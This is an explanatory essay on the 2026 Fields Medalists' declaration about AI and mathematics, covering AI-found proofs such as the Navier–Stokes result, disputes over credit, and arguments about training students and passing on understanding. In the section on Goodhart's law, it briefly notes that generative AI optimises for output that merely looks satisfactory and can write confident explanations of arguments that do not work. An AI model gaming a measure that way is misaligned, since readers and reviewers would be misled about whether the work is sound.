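# Training, authorship and the passing on of knowledge in the Fields Medalists' 2026 declaration on AI and mathematics

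## What the declaration says and what led to it

On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a declaration about artificial intelligence. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, calls the Fields Medal the highest prize in mathematics. The signatories argue that AI companies, in their race to solve famous problems, are harming mathematics and the people who practise it. They worry about how students learn to do research, about credit for earlier work, and about whether mathematicians will keep passing ideas on to one another.

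The International Mathematical Union awards the Fields Medal every four years to between two and four mathematicians under 40, so the signatories span several generations. Pierre Deligne won his medal in 1978 and Yu Deng won his in 2026, but 18 of the 25 signatories won theirs in 2006 or later. Not every living medalist signed. Six days after the declaration, Gowers (2026) gave his reasons for not signing in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*.

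Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, posted the declaration on his blog. He wrote in his introduction that it grew out of a week of discussions among the medalists (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). He called it unfortunate that they had no time for the kind of consultation behind the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI and mathematics that a working group developed over eight months (The Next Web, 2026). The medalists decided that the situation was too urgent to wait. They then opened the list to everyone else, and within a week, by 18 September, it had more than 7,000 signatures (Proofs and Prompts, 2026, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*). The count does not measure opinion across the profession, because the list did not record mathematicians who disagreed.

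A mathematical proof is an argument that leads by logical steps from axioms and established results to a new statement, and rules out exceptions. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. Many open problems are conjectures, which are statements that mathematicians suspect are true but have not proved. Mathematicians can settle a conjecture by proving it or by finding a single counterexample. A good share of what AI systems found in 2026 consisted of counterexamples.

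### The text

The declaration has nine short paragraphs. The signatories begin by acknowledging that large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They object to AI companies' reasons for solving these problems, but never suggest that the proofs are wrong. A company with a new model needs a benchmark, a task that shows how capable the model is and lets people compare it with others, and a famous open problem makes an impressive one. The signatories call the push to use problems this way "detrimental to the science of mathematics, and to the mathematical community".

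The word "misalignment" comes from AI safety research, where it usually means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. In the opening paragraph, the signatories instead apply it to people, writing that the companies' goals have diverged from those of mathematicians. Later they use the word for a gap "between the outcome of the use of AI and its initial purpose", which they also expect in other scientific and creative professions. This kind of gap can arise even when no company has the wrong priorities, for example when a well-meaning student asks a chatbot for the answer to an exercise.

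Between these two passages the signatories describe how a solved problem used to become common knowledge. Famous problems served as "landmarks and lighthouses", because anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea. Other mathematicians then gave talks about the solution, discussed it and simplified it, ideally until there was a textbook version that a graduate student or even an undergraduate could follow. Decades or centuries later, a few ideas became tools that everybody uses. On this account, mathematicians pursued solutions as a "tool and proxy" for understanding, because understanding usually came with them. The signatories fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements will deliver the solutions without the understanding. Tao (2026) had developed the same idea about three weeks earlier in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at the International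 Congress of Mathematicians.

The declaration discusses students in two passages. In the fourth paragraph, the signatories call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources and explain that supervisors often suggest problems "with the core intention of developing skills". The answer to a beginner's problem may matter little to anyone, but working on it helps the beginner learn to do research. In the seventh paragraph, the signatories add that years of training used to produce both the answer and the ability to ask new questions, and that AI systems increasingly produce the answer directly. Together, the passages suggest a concern that the signatories don't state: if a machine can solve the problems beginners would have practised on, beginners may not get that practice. The signatories offer no evidence that students have stopped learning, and they could hardly have had any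 in September 2026, less than four months after the first of the big results.

The declaration discusses credit in two sentences. The signatories write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up, for isolating the new methods or for citing relevant earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They discuss attribution, which means saying whose earlier ideas a result rests on, but not authorship, which concerns who is named as having found the result and who answers for its correctness. They do not say whose name belongs on a proof that a machine found, or whether the machine could be named. They raise "questions" without accusing anyone, and they cite no particular paper.

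In the same paragraph, the signatories write that without "willing mathematicians" to develop the ideas that AI systems produce and fit them into the rest of mathematics, those ideas would never quite come to life, and the "human transmission chain" that links one mathematician to the next would break. Willingness matters because a person who finds a proof usually wants others to understand it and will spend years explaining it, whereas a machine's proof has no such advocate until a mathematician volunteers. The signatories predict a loss only if too few volunteer, so one can check their concern against what mathematicians go on to do.

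### What the signatories do not ask for

The declaration comes closest to a demand in its last two paragraphs. The signatories first grant that AI could enhance and accelerate "genuine mathematical study and understanding", and that their profession will have to adapt. They write that whether the changes help the field or destroy it will depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology". They then say that these issues "must be addressed urgently" by mathematicians, the companies and society more broadly.

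The declaration contains no rules, no timetable and no plan for a forum where the parties could meet. The signatories do not ask the companies to stop or slow their work on open problems, and they do not say what they want done first. They name no company and do not mention the Navier–Stokes equations, although a result about those equations was widely reported that week. This vagueness may well have helped the 25 signatories agree within a week, but it also lets supporters and critics read quite different demands into the same nine paragraphs.

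### From May to September 2026

In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto estimated that the best results from then-current models were at about the level of a contest problem. Alberto (2026), who writes the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes this estimate in an account of the year and says it was obsolete by May.

On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a plane. Mathematicians had expected this number to grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more pairs than expected, by a factor of a fixed power of *n*.

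Company announcements are a skewed sample because, as Tao points out in his essay, companies publish successes and keep quiet about failures. He contrasts them with a controlled test called First Proof. Working mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems that they had already solved but whose solutions nobody had posted online, and experts refereed the attempts of four AI systems built on models that were public by 28 May. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the referees judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. Each problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars in computing.

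A string of results appeared in July, and Alberto traces most of them to social media posts. On 10 July GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available OpenAI model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which was about 50 years old. The conjecture states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some set of loops covers every link exactly twice. The user's prompt told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up, and it returned a proof after one hour. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that the company's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. Disproofs of the Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture (30 years old) and the Maxwell conjecture (153 years old) followed by the end of the month.

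Then, on 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had settled or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems. They included how densely spheres can pack together in spaces of many dimensions, and whether every group (the algebraic structure that mathematicians use to describe symmetry) has a property called soficity. Not every group has it. A customer would have paid about $2,000 in usage charges to find all ten solutions. The model also rewrote each argument in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step, which is known as formal verification.

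Complaints about credit started within days. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results, on sphere packing and on groups, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed there had been no progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade, and it changed the wording. The signatories' sentence on "attribution and plagiarism questions" does not mention this episode, but most mathematicians who read it in September would have known about it.

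Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google had reported advances by early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on equations of this kind, wrote in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* (2026) that each of the most striking results produces a particular example, often a very complicated one, through a search that follows human ideas but goes far beyond what people could carry out unaided. This description fits the disproofs well and the cycle double cover proof less well. It does not fit several of the August results, because those establish a bound that holds for every case.

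### The Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September OpenAI announced the result that set off the declaration. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution found by an unreleased OpenAI model. The problem is one of seven that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, offering $1 million for each. Mathematicians had previously settled only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

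The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density they read:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and moment, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume. Engineers and forecasters use the equations daily, but nobody knew whether a motion that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether the speed somewhere can become infinite within a finite time. Mathematicians call such a breakdown a singularity, or a blowup. Viscosity works against it by evening out differences in speed.

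Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, listed four statements and counted a proof of any one as a solution. According to statements A and B, a smooth motion always stays smooth if there is no outside force. According to statements C and D, some smooth starting motion breaks down under some smooth outside force. OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its example, the fluid starts at rest, the force stays smooth throughout, and the total energy stays finite up to the singularity.

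The rules allow a force, f, but the task is difficult because f must stay smooth. Any motion whose speed goes to infinity solves the equation if f is defined as whatever remains when the motion is inserted, but that f will normally become infinite too. To keep f smooth, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that what remains is smooth. The system achieved this with a vortex that spirals inward, speeding up as it shrinks and stretching into a long, thin strand.

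However, statements A and C could both be true. Klainerman calls the forced problem much weaker and thinks Fefferman made a mistake in admitting it. He is right that the proof left open whether a fluid that nobody stirs can break down, which is probably what most people take the question to be. But the forced version was in the official rules for 26 years, and a human who proved it would also have solved the Millennium problem. The result does not threaten anything practical either. In *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, Freiberger (2026) reassured readers that planes will stay in the sky and weather forecasts will still be meaningful.

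The proof also drew on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They layered infinitely many well-behaved solutions into a cascade whose sum has a singularity, and by 2023 they had made this work for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, and making it smooth was the remaining problem.

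According to OpenAI, its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of AI agents (copies of the model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another) to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that smooth motion lasts, others that it breaks down. After roughly 50 hours, about 100 agents first found a singularity in the Euler equations with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents over from the other problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used another AI tool to pass the best insights between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. They had a proof on 5 September, some 88 hours after the first agents started, and had by then exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours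 to write the argument in Lean and check it. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the official problem, but the computer has checked every step of the proof.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) used OpenAI's public prices to estimate that the solution cost $6 million to $10 million. That is several thousand times the cost of all ten August results, and no university department could have paid it on a hunch. The problem has no immediate practical use. OpenAI said it launched the effort to "evaluate" its new model and published the proof to report on its models' progress. It did not intend to claim the prize. This account directly supports the signatories' statement that companies treat open problems as benchmarks, though it comes from one company and concerns one problem.

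Their remark about haste also fits the events of that week. The announcement came three days after the proof, and specialists found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had used several AI models to solve closely related problems. Buckmaster released that work twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and a dispute over credit began immediately. The two had planned a more elegant write-up, but published what they had after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he described as "AI slop".

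Tao had been publicly hopeful about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months before the declaration. On 9 September, Howlett reports, he wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement" and complained that the companies were racing to build powerful autonomous systems "regardless of their actual value to society". The declaration followed two days later. The Navier–Stokes announcement cannot fully explain it, however. If Tao's "last week" of discussions is literal, the medalists began talking around 4 September, before the agents had finished. Other mathematicians launched an Association for Human Mathematics in the same week as the announcement, having also started work on it before the news broke.

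## The signatories' case that solving problems is not the goal

A mathematician who solves a hard problem gets a proof, but she also becomes better at research, knows whose ideas she built on, and can explain the argument to other people. An AI system that solves the same problem may produce little besides the proof. No student has learned anything by finding it, no one can say from memory which papers the key ideas came from, and no one is ready to give a talk about it. This difference underlies the signatories' phrase "tool and proxy" and their concerns about training, credit and transmission.

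In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a talk from May 2026, Tao listed what collaborators gain while trying to prove a conjecture. They see how the proof connects to earlier work and what questions follow from it. They learn which technique deals with which difficulty, and they find a story to tell about the whole. They also train themselves, and later their readers, to solve problems. Mathematicians rarely had to state these aims, because anyone who pursued the proof achieved the rest along the way. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, makes a similar point in economic terms in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). He calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product, and argues that AI pushes the cost of theorems towards zero while understanding stays as scarce as before.

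### Seven goals and one proxy

Tao's August essay gives the fullest version of the argument. He asks readers to suppose, whether or not they welcome the prospect, that AI systems will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level mathematical tasks at a reasonable cost, and he works out what follows. He compares the situation with the crisis in the foundations of mathematics between about 1900 and 1930, when paradoxes in set theory forced mathematicians to write down rules of reasoning that they had always taken for granted. He thinks they will now have to write down their values too.

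Tao knows of no official list of the goals of mathematics, so he offers a partial one: solving problems, developing new theories and techniques, understanding the world, building and sustaining a community, training the next generation and letting it set the subject's direction, adding to a shared body of knowledge, and making things of lasting beauty.

These goals used to advance together. A mathematician working on a hard problem would invent a technique, others would take it up and teach it to students, someone would write the textbook, and the theory might turn out to be useful elsewhere. A department that hired whoever solved the hardest problems therefore usually advanced the other goals too, and nobody had to spell them out.

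Goodhart's law describes how such an arrangement fails. The economist Charles Goodhart observed the effect in monetary policy in 1975, and Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure works only as long as people have no easier way of raising it than doing the thing it stands for. Mathematicians have already seen this with publication counts and journal impact factors, which, as Collas points out, stopped tracking what they once did when people began to aim at them.

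Tao gives two reasons to expect AI to set off the same effect with solved problems. The technical reason is that generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, which makes it unusually good at meeting a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. The economic reason is that the AI industry profits from achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote, and solved problems are among the easiest to quote. Collas adds that a company that advertises its models with solved problems both produces the measure and sells it.

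The economic reason is the better of the two. OpenAI itself said that it took on the Navier–Stokes problem to evaluate a model. The technical reason applies well to prose, since a model can write a confident explanation of an argument that does not work. It applies poorly to a proof that a computer has checked line by line, because such a proof cannot merely look correct. A proof can still be correct without being understood, but that would be true even if AI systems had no tendency to fake anything.

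### From a first proof to the textbook

Tao next divides problem-solving into stages. He starts with the crudest goal, finding as many solutions as possible, and asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued only that. Each answer adds a stage, until he has five: a result must be found, verified, clearly communicated, accepted by the community and put into canonical form.

People who care only about finding proofs will produce many wrong ones. Any mathematician with a public email address is used to receiving purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Formal verification catches wrong proofs, but a correct proof may still be one that nobody understands, including the person who prompted the model. By August this was already happening on a small scale. The Erdős problems database, a website that collects mathematical problems, held dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many were probably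 correct, but for a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for them, and several submitters had said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

The signatories therefore call for clear communication, at which AI systems had a mixed record. Tao found their spelling, grammar and formatting nearly flawless, but they tended to spend too long on trivial steps and too little on the new idea, and they often failed to relate the result to earlier work. Even a well-written paper adds little to its field until other mathematicians have digested it and begun to use it. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, but neither they nor their software can accept the result on the field's behalf. Editors and referees do much of that work, voluntarily and largely without credit.

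A result reaches canonical form when mathematicians have restated it in its natural generality, replaced the first proof with the right one, connected it to neighbouring results and put it into textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage, and the one that AI can do least to speed up. He says AI companies depend on it because they train their models on theories that mathematicians have tidied up over centuries. Collas reports, citing practitioners, that companies found published papers and online forums inadequate as training material and had to commission new texts from mathematicians. If so, the companies have a selfish reason to want this work to continue, at least until their models can learn without it.

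### Why a proof can be too well written

Tao argues that authors can polish a proof too much. The parts of an argument that an author found hard leave traces in the write-up, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma (a smaller result proved on the way to the main one), a change of notation, or a paragraph that the author has plainly rewritten several times. These traces show the reader where to slow down. Tao calls them natural friction and distinguishes them from artificial friction, such as typos and poor organisation. A model that polishes the text may remove both, so that the hardest step reads as smoothly as the routine ones and the proof becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from".

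Tao's evidence is a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, which Tao covered in annotations when he was young and, by his own account, very frustrated. He learned how Bourgain thought by working through such papers, and eventually he sought them out. But Tao is hardly a typical reader, and we don't hear from the students who gave up on Bourgain. Tao's experience also doesn't show that the friction has to come from a human author. An editor could mark the hard steps in a machine's proof, and perhaps a model could too, though neither could give an honest record of where a person got stuck finding the proof, since a machine found it.

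### When proofs arrive faster than people can digest them

Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up readably, and papers faster than volunteers can referee them. He calls this a move from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, prizes, hiring criteria and the custom of honouring whoever proves a result first all date from the time of scarcity. He concedes that overworked referees, a growing literature and ever longer, more specialised proofs were problems before AI, but he expects AI to make them markedly worse.

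Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the mathematicians in some field can understand 50 new proofs a year and used to find 40. Each new proof added one result that people understood, so the number of proofs was a fair measure of progress. If AI raises the supply to 200 a year while people can still understand only 50, the backlog grows by 150 proofs a year.

| After | Proofs found | Proofs digested | Backlog | Years to clear it if no more arrived |
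|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 50 | 150 | 3 |
| 5 years | 1,000 | 250 | 750 | 15 |
| 10 years | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 30 |

One more proof now adds to the backlog of undigested proofs without adding to what the field understands. If better tools let people digest 100 proofs a year, the backlog after five years would still be 500. The number of proofs will be a fair measure of understanding again only when people can digest them as fast as new ones appear.

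Tao (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Math 2.0*, the slides for a public lecture at Caltech in October. He writes that solving problems was a largely accurate proxy while proofs were scarce, but that continuing to optimise for it blindly is now "actively harmful". The arithmetic alone does not establish this. It shows that extra proofs can become useless, but unread proofs harm nobody, and mathematicians could digest the best 50 each year and ignore the other 150.

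But they would have to know which 50 to read. The difficulty of finding proofs used to filter out some unimportant questions, since few people would spend three years on a question that nobody cared about. Somebody also has to look at the other 150 before rejecting them. If referees do this, it takes up some of the limited time available for reading, and fewer than 50 are digested. Abundance could plausibly do real damage in both these ways, and both depend on how mathematicians organise their reading.

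### Running out of good problems

Another of Tao's reasons for thinking that too much problem-solving does harm concerns the supply of problems. The signatories hint at it when they write that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground". In a series of Mastodon posts on 3 September, Tao (2026) had described how this might happen with the Navier–Stokes equations. He valued the problem for the mathematics it might inspire rather than for any practical use. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, he called the Millennium problems focus points that attract effort.

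Until recently he had expected Navier–Stokes to become one of the best examples of AI helping mathematicians, with AI tools contributing both to the solution and to the progress that followed. By 3 September he thought it increasingly realistic that a mostly AI-generated solution would appear in a way that "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances". eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises the scenario he feared as one in which a company would run the entire search internally with enormous computing power, hide the process and add almost nothing to mathematics. OpenAI announced its solution five days later. It published the proof and a fairly detailed account of how its agents had worked, so it did not hide the process entirely.

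Tao (2026) argued on the day of the announcement that mathematics could run out of fruitful problems even though it has infinitely many problems, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run out of drinking water. Anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of pi, but finding it would probably teach nobody anything. Fruitful problems are much rarer, because they must be neither too easy nor hopelessly out of reach for known techniques.

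Later in the same thread, Tao (2026) argued that AI has also made promising problems harder to recognise. Nobody outside the AI companies knows the limits of their models, partly because the companies do not disclose their failures. He wrote that promising problems are now the scarce resource, and that even a rumour that someone is working on one can trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. Rumours set off OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which supports his point. Mathematicians might respond by no longer sharing their best ideas with one another, which would reverse centuries of open science. This would hinder the passing on of knowledge even before anyone had a proof to digest.

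### What Tao recommends

Tao ends his essay with advice for mathematicians, not for companies. He quotes four of the 23 recommendations in the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. Authors should disclose the AI tools they use. They should make a referee's work easier by giving complete references and, where feasible, formal proofs. Credit and responsibility should remain with human beings. Because AI tools are poor at attribution, authors should try to find the sources that made a result possible, and say so openly if they cannot do this satisfactorily. Tao most wants to avoid people using AI secretly for fear of criticism. He discloses that he used it for the essay to search the literature, draw diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his slides into a paper.

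His own proposals go further. He wants mathematicians to give less prestige to being first with a proof and more to explaining, refereeing and putting mathematics into canonical form. He would let journals use AI to flag papers with missing attribution or incoherent writing, but would keep human referees. He would restrict AI quite tightly in training young mathematicians, because "the goal of training a mathematician is not achieved by producing correct homework".

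Tao's most concrete proposal is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. The rule would restore the old link between solving and understanding by requiring at least one person who has done both. Journals could enforce it, but OpenAI did not need a journal to publish its Navier–Stokes proof. Authors who held back a correct proof because they could not explain it would also keep it from other people who might have learned to explain it.

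To follow the advice to reward explanation, mathematicians would have to give up a habit of their own. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, an April 2026 essay that Tao cites, Bessis jokes about the profession's unwritten scoring system, in which definitions earn nothing, explanatory writing counts against you and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as "work for second-rate minds". If Bessis is right, mathematicians had for generations judged one another by the problems they solved, before AI companies adopted the same measure and did very well by it.

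### Other signatories, and Tao's change of mind

Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had given his reasons in June, when he welcomed the Leiden Declaration. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, he says that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, so mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He compares ideas to children that people must nurture over years. He would not want AI to educate his children, and he does not use it to think about mathematics either. He also avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can. In September, the signatories likewise write of nurturing students and ideas until they can "live a life of their own".

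James Maynard of the University of Oxford sounded less settled. Days after OpenAI published its ten results in August, he told The Verge for its article *The AI takeover of mathematics has begun* that he had spent much of the past year "soul searching" about the future of the field. Martin Hairer commented on early versions of Tao's lecture, so he knew the argument before he signed. The declaration does not give separate reasons for individual signatories, so Hairer's and Hugo Duminil-Copin's signatures show only that they agree with the joint text.

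Tao works very differently from Scholze. According to OpenAI's March article *Terence Tao* (2026), he said in September 2024 that using one of the company's models felt like advising a mediocre graduate student. By early 2026 he was regularly using ChatGPT to produce code and images for his research. OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026), also from March, records an event he held with the company's chief research officer. In June Quanta Magazine profiled him as an evangelist for AI in mathematics.

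By 9 September, Tao had mixed feelings about his OpenAI video. Tao (2026) explains in *Math 2.0* that recent events had also significantly altered his Caltech lecture, which he had planned more than a year ahead under the title "Machine Assisted Proof". He now spoke of an "excessive emphasis" on having AI solve open problems automatically.

His confidence in the companies fell a long way between March and September, but he seems to have kept his confidence in the tools. In the same lecture he described a future in which AI tools help to sustain the mathematical community, and FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports that he told an audience at Harvard in November that the future was "quite bright". The main argument predates the quarrel over Navier–Stokes, since he was already listing the unstated goals of a research project in May.

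### Which steps are argued and which are assumed

Tao openly assumes that AI systems will become capable of research-level mathematics, which looked like a safe assumption by September 2026. He and the other signatories also assume that understanding is the goal of mathematics, as William Thurston argued in a well-known 1994 essay. This is a value judgment, and a company that only wants answers need not share it.

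In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) gives such a company a reason to care. He argues that nobody can separate useful answers from understanding, because people who lack the understanding cannot work out what they need to ask. This argument is persuasive but leaves open how many results people need to understand, and how deeply.

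Tao gives a typical story, but no systematic evidence, for the claim that solutions used to bring understanding. The claim is still easy to believe, because until recently somebody had to find each proof, and that person normally understood it. Tao does argue for his next claim, that heavy optimisation breaks the link between solving a problem and understanding it, and the companies' incentives give him good grounds.

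The weakest part of the case is the assumption that digestion will stay slow. In the invented example, the backlog exists only because people's capacity stays at 50 while the supply of proofs grows. Tao grants that AI systems will probably get considerably better at explaining proofs, but he assumes that community acceptance and canonical form will remain slow and human, and he gives little argument for this. A model that answers a reader's questions about a proof might also speed up digestion. Quanta Magazine reported in October that human experts had already unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, but it contrasted this with other recent AI proofs.

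Tao also offers only an analogy and a forecast as evidence that a solved problem loses its teaching value. Gowers, who did not sign, recalls learning a lot at about age 11 from trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with a case that Leonhard Euler had proved more than 200 years earlier. But he did not know about Euler's proof, which a child today could find in seconds.

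## Critics who think the declaration misjudges mathematics or AI

The signatories' case rests on the premise that mathematicians solve problems in order to understand. Gowers thinks this is untrue of many mathematicians, himself included. Other critics accept the premise but think the signatories exaggerate the harm or blame the wrong cause.

### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

Gowers agrees with much of the declaration, including the claim that mathematicians face a crisis. He does not want to join an opposing camp, and he worries that the community could become bitterly divided. He objects mainly to the signatories' description of solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. He thinks this could imply that a large fraction of mathematicians have the wrong temperament.

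Gowers takes his alternative from "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", an essay he wrote about 25 years earlier. It describes a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who value understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems to those who solve problems mainly because it helps them understand. Gowers finds mathematicians all along the spectrum and thinks this has been good for the subject so far, but he is much less certain about the future.

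Until recently it hardly mattered whether a mathematician cared more about solving problems or about understanding the mathematics. Two people might work on the same theorem about prime numbers, one because she wants to solve the problem and the other because he wants to know how primes behave. Both need new ideas, and they might write much the same paper. But if a machine proves the theorem first, he gets a proof to study, while she loses the chance to solve the problem herself. The signatories' account leaves out her loss because it treats solutions as only a proxy. On that view, a machine that finds a solution takes nothing she should have wanted for its own sake.

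Gowers says his attitude is very similar to that of Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and also did not sign the declaration. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), Tsimerman says that truth and beauty are there when you zoom out, but "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". In May he had written on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly through solving problems, and that if this disappears, many of them "might not want to do it anymore". He expects AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years, and has stopped taking graduate students.

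Both men have ties to OpenAI. Tsimerman announced on 23 July that he was joining the company's safety team, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He had posted his view of motivation more than two months earlier. Gowers gets free access to OpenAI's best models, sometimes a few days before release, but the company has never paid him. AI has also overtaken the work of his group in Cambridge, which was trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights.

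A signatory could answer that the purpose of a profession need not match the motives of its members. A surgeon may mostly enjoy difficult operations, but hospitals employ surgeons to make patients well. Tsimerman's career fits this answer, because he wanted to win while his adviser at Princeton, Peter Sarnak, wanted him to learn what makes hard problems hard. As a graduate student, Tsimerman spent eight months reading theory, grew anxious and begged Sarnak for a problem. Quanta Magazine reports that after Tsimerman's first success, Sarnak kept giving him problems that were too hard. When Tsimerman said he had got nowhere, Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another.

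Other mathematicians benefited too. Tsimerman likes to use tools from one area in another, where they give him an advantage over the established experts. In 2018 he and two colleagues used tools from number theory to prove Griffiths' conjecture, a prediction from the 1970s about geometric spaces. In doing so they built a general framework that mathematicians can use on other spaces. Sarnak calls him both a problem-solver and a theory-builder. A competitive person can evidently produce a great deal of shared understanding. The signatories fear that a machine's solution will not bring the same by-products.

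This answer supports the signatories' concern but not their wording. They could have warned about lost by-products without calling problem-solving "only" a tool. Tao's August essay lists solving problems as one of several goals of mathematics.

Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026), in *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, take a very different attitude from Tsimerman's. They suggest that if mathematicians cannot separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing their own ability, the present uncertainty may reveal a problem with how they see the work. That may be good advice, but it does not refute Gowers, who is describing what people enjoy. If Tsimerman is right that many mathematicians would quit, the community would also lose whatever they would have taught and explained.

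Gowers sees much the same danger to collective understanding as the signatories do, although he rejects their account of what mathematicians are for. He suspects that most of them worry less about what any one mathematician understands than about what mathematicians understand together. In an earlier blog post, which Understanding AI quotes, he imagined a vastly larger literature for which "there is no corresponding community of human experts". Almost all of mathematics would then be like the areas that survive only in decades-old papers that nobody reads.

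### Theorems that nobody has digested

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts in a response published by Proofs and Prompts on 18 September that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, although its proof takes up thousands of pages and no individual can fully absorb it. He expects AI to bring another such change.

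History supports Enayat (2026), who cites the four colour theorem in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a huge number of cases. Anyone could rerun the program, but nobody could realistically read the whole proof. Philosophers and mathematicians argued about what sort of knowledge this was, and the theorem is now a standard part of mathematics.

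But Enayat also uses the episode to distinguish between certifying that a statement is true and showing why it is true. He draws on a 1999 essay by Yehuda Rav, who argued that proofs contain methods, strategies and connections to other problems, and that the theorem is only a summary. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could decide any properly stated mathematical question. Today's AI systems are better than Rav's machine in one respect, because they give a proof along with the answer, and people can study the proof to extract its methods.

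Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce. He writes that this may take a "village of mathematicians" and could usefully force them to decide what is worth understanding. The signatories similarly write that ideas produced by AI need "willing mathematicians", but they and Nguyen disagree about whether enough people will volunteer.

Nguyen also argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, so building on formally verified machine proofs would simply give them more tools. This is true of individuals, but a mathematician who borrows a theorem from another field can normally ask someone who understands it, or at least read a book by such a person. Different people understood different parts of even the classification of finite simple groups, whereas there may be nobody who understands a machine's proof.

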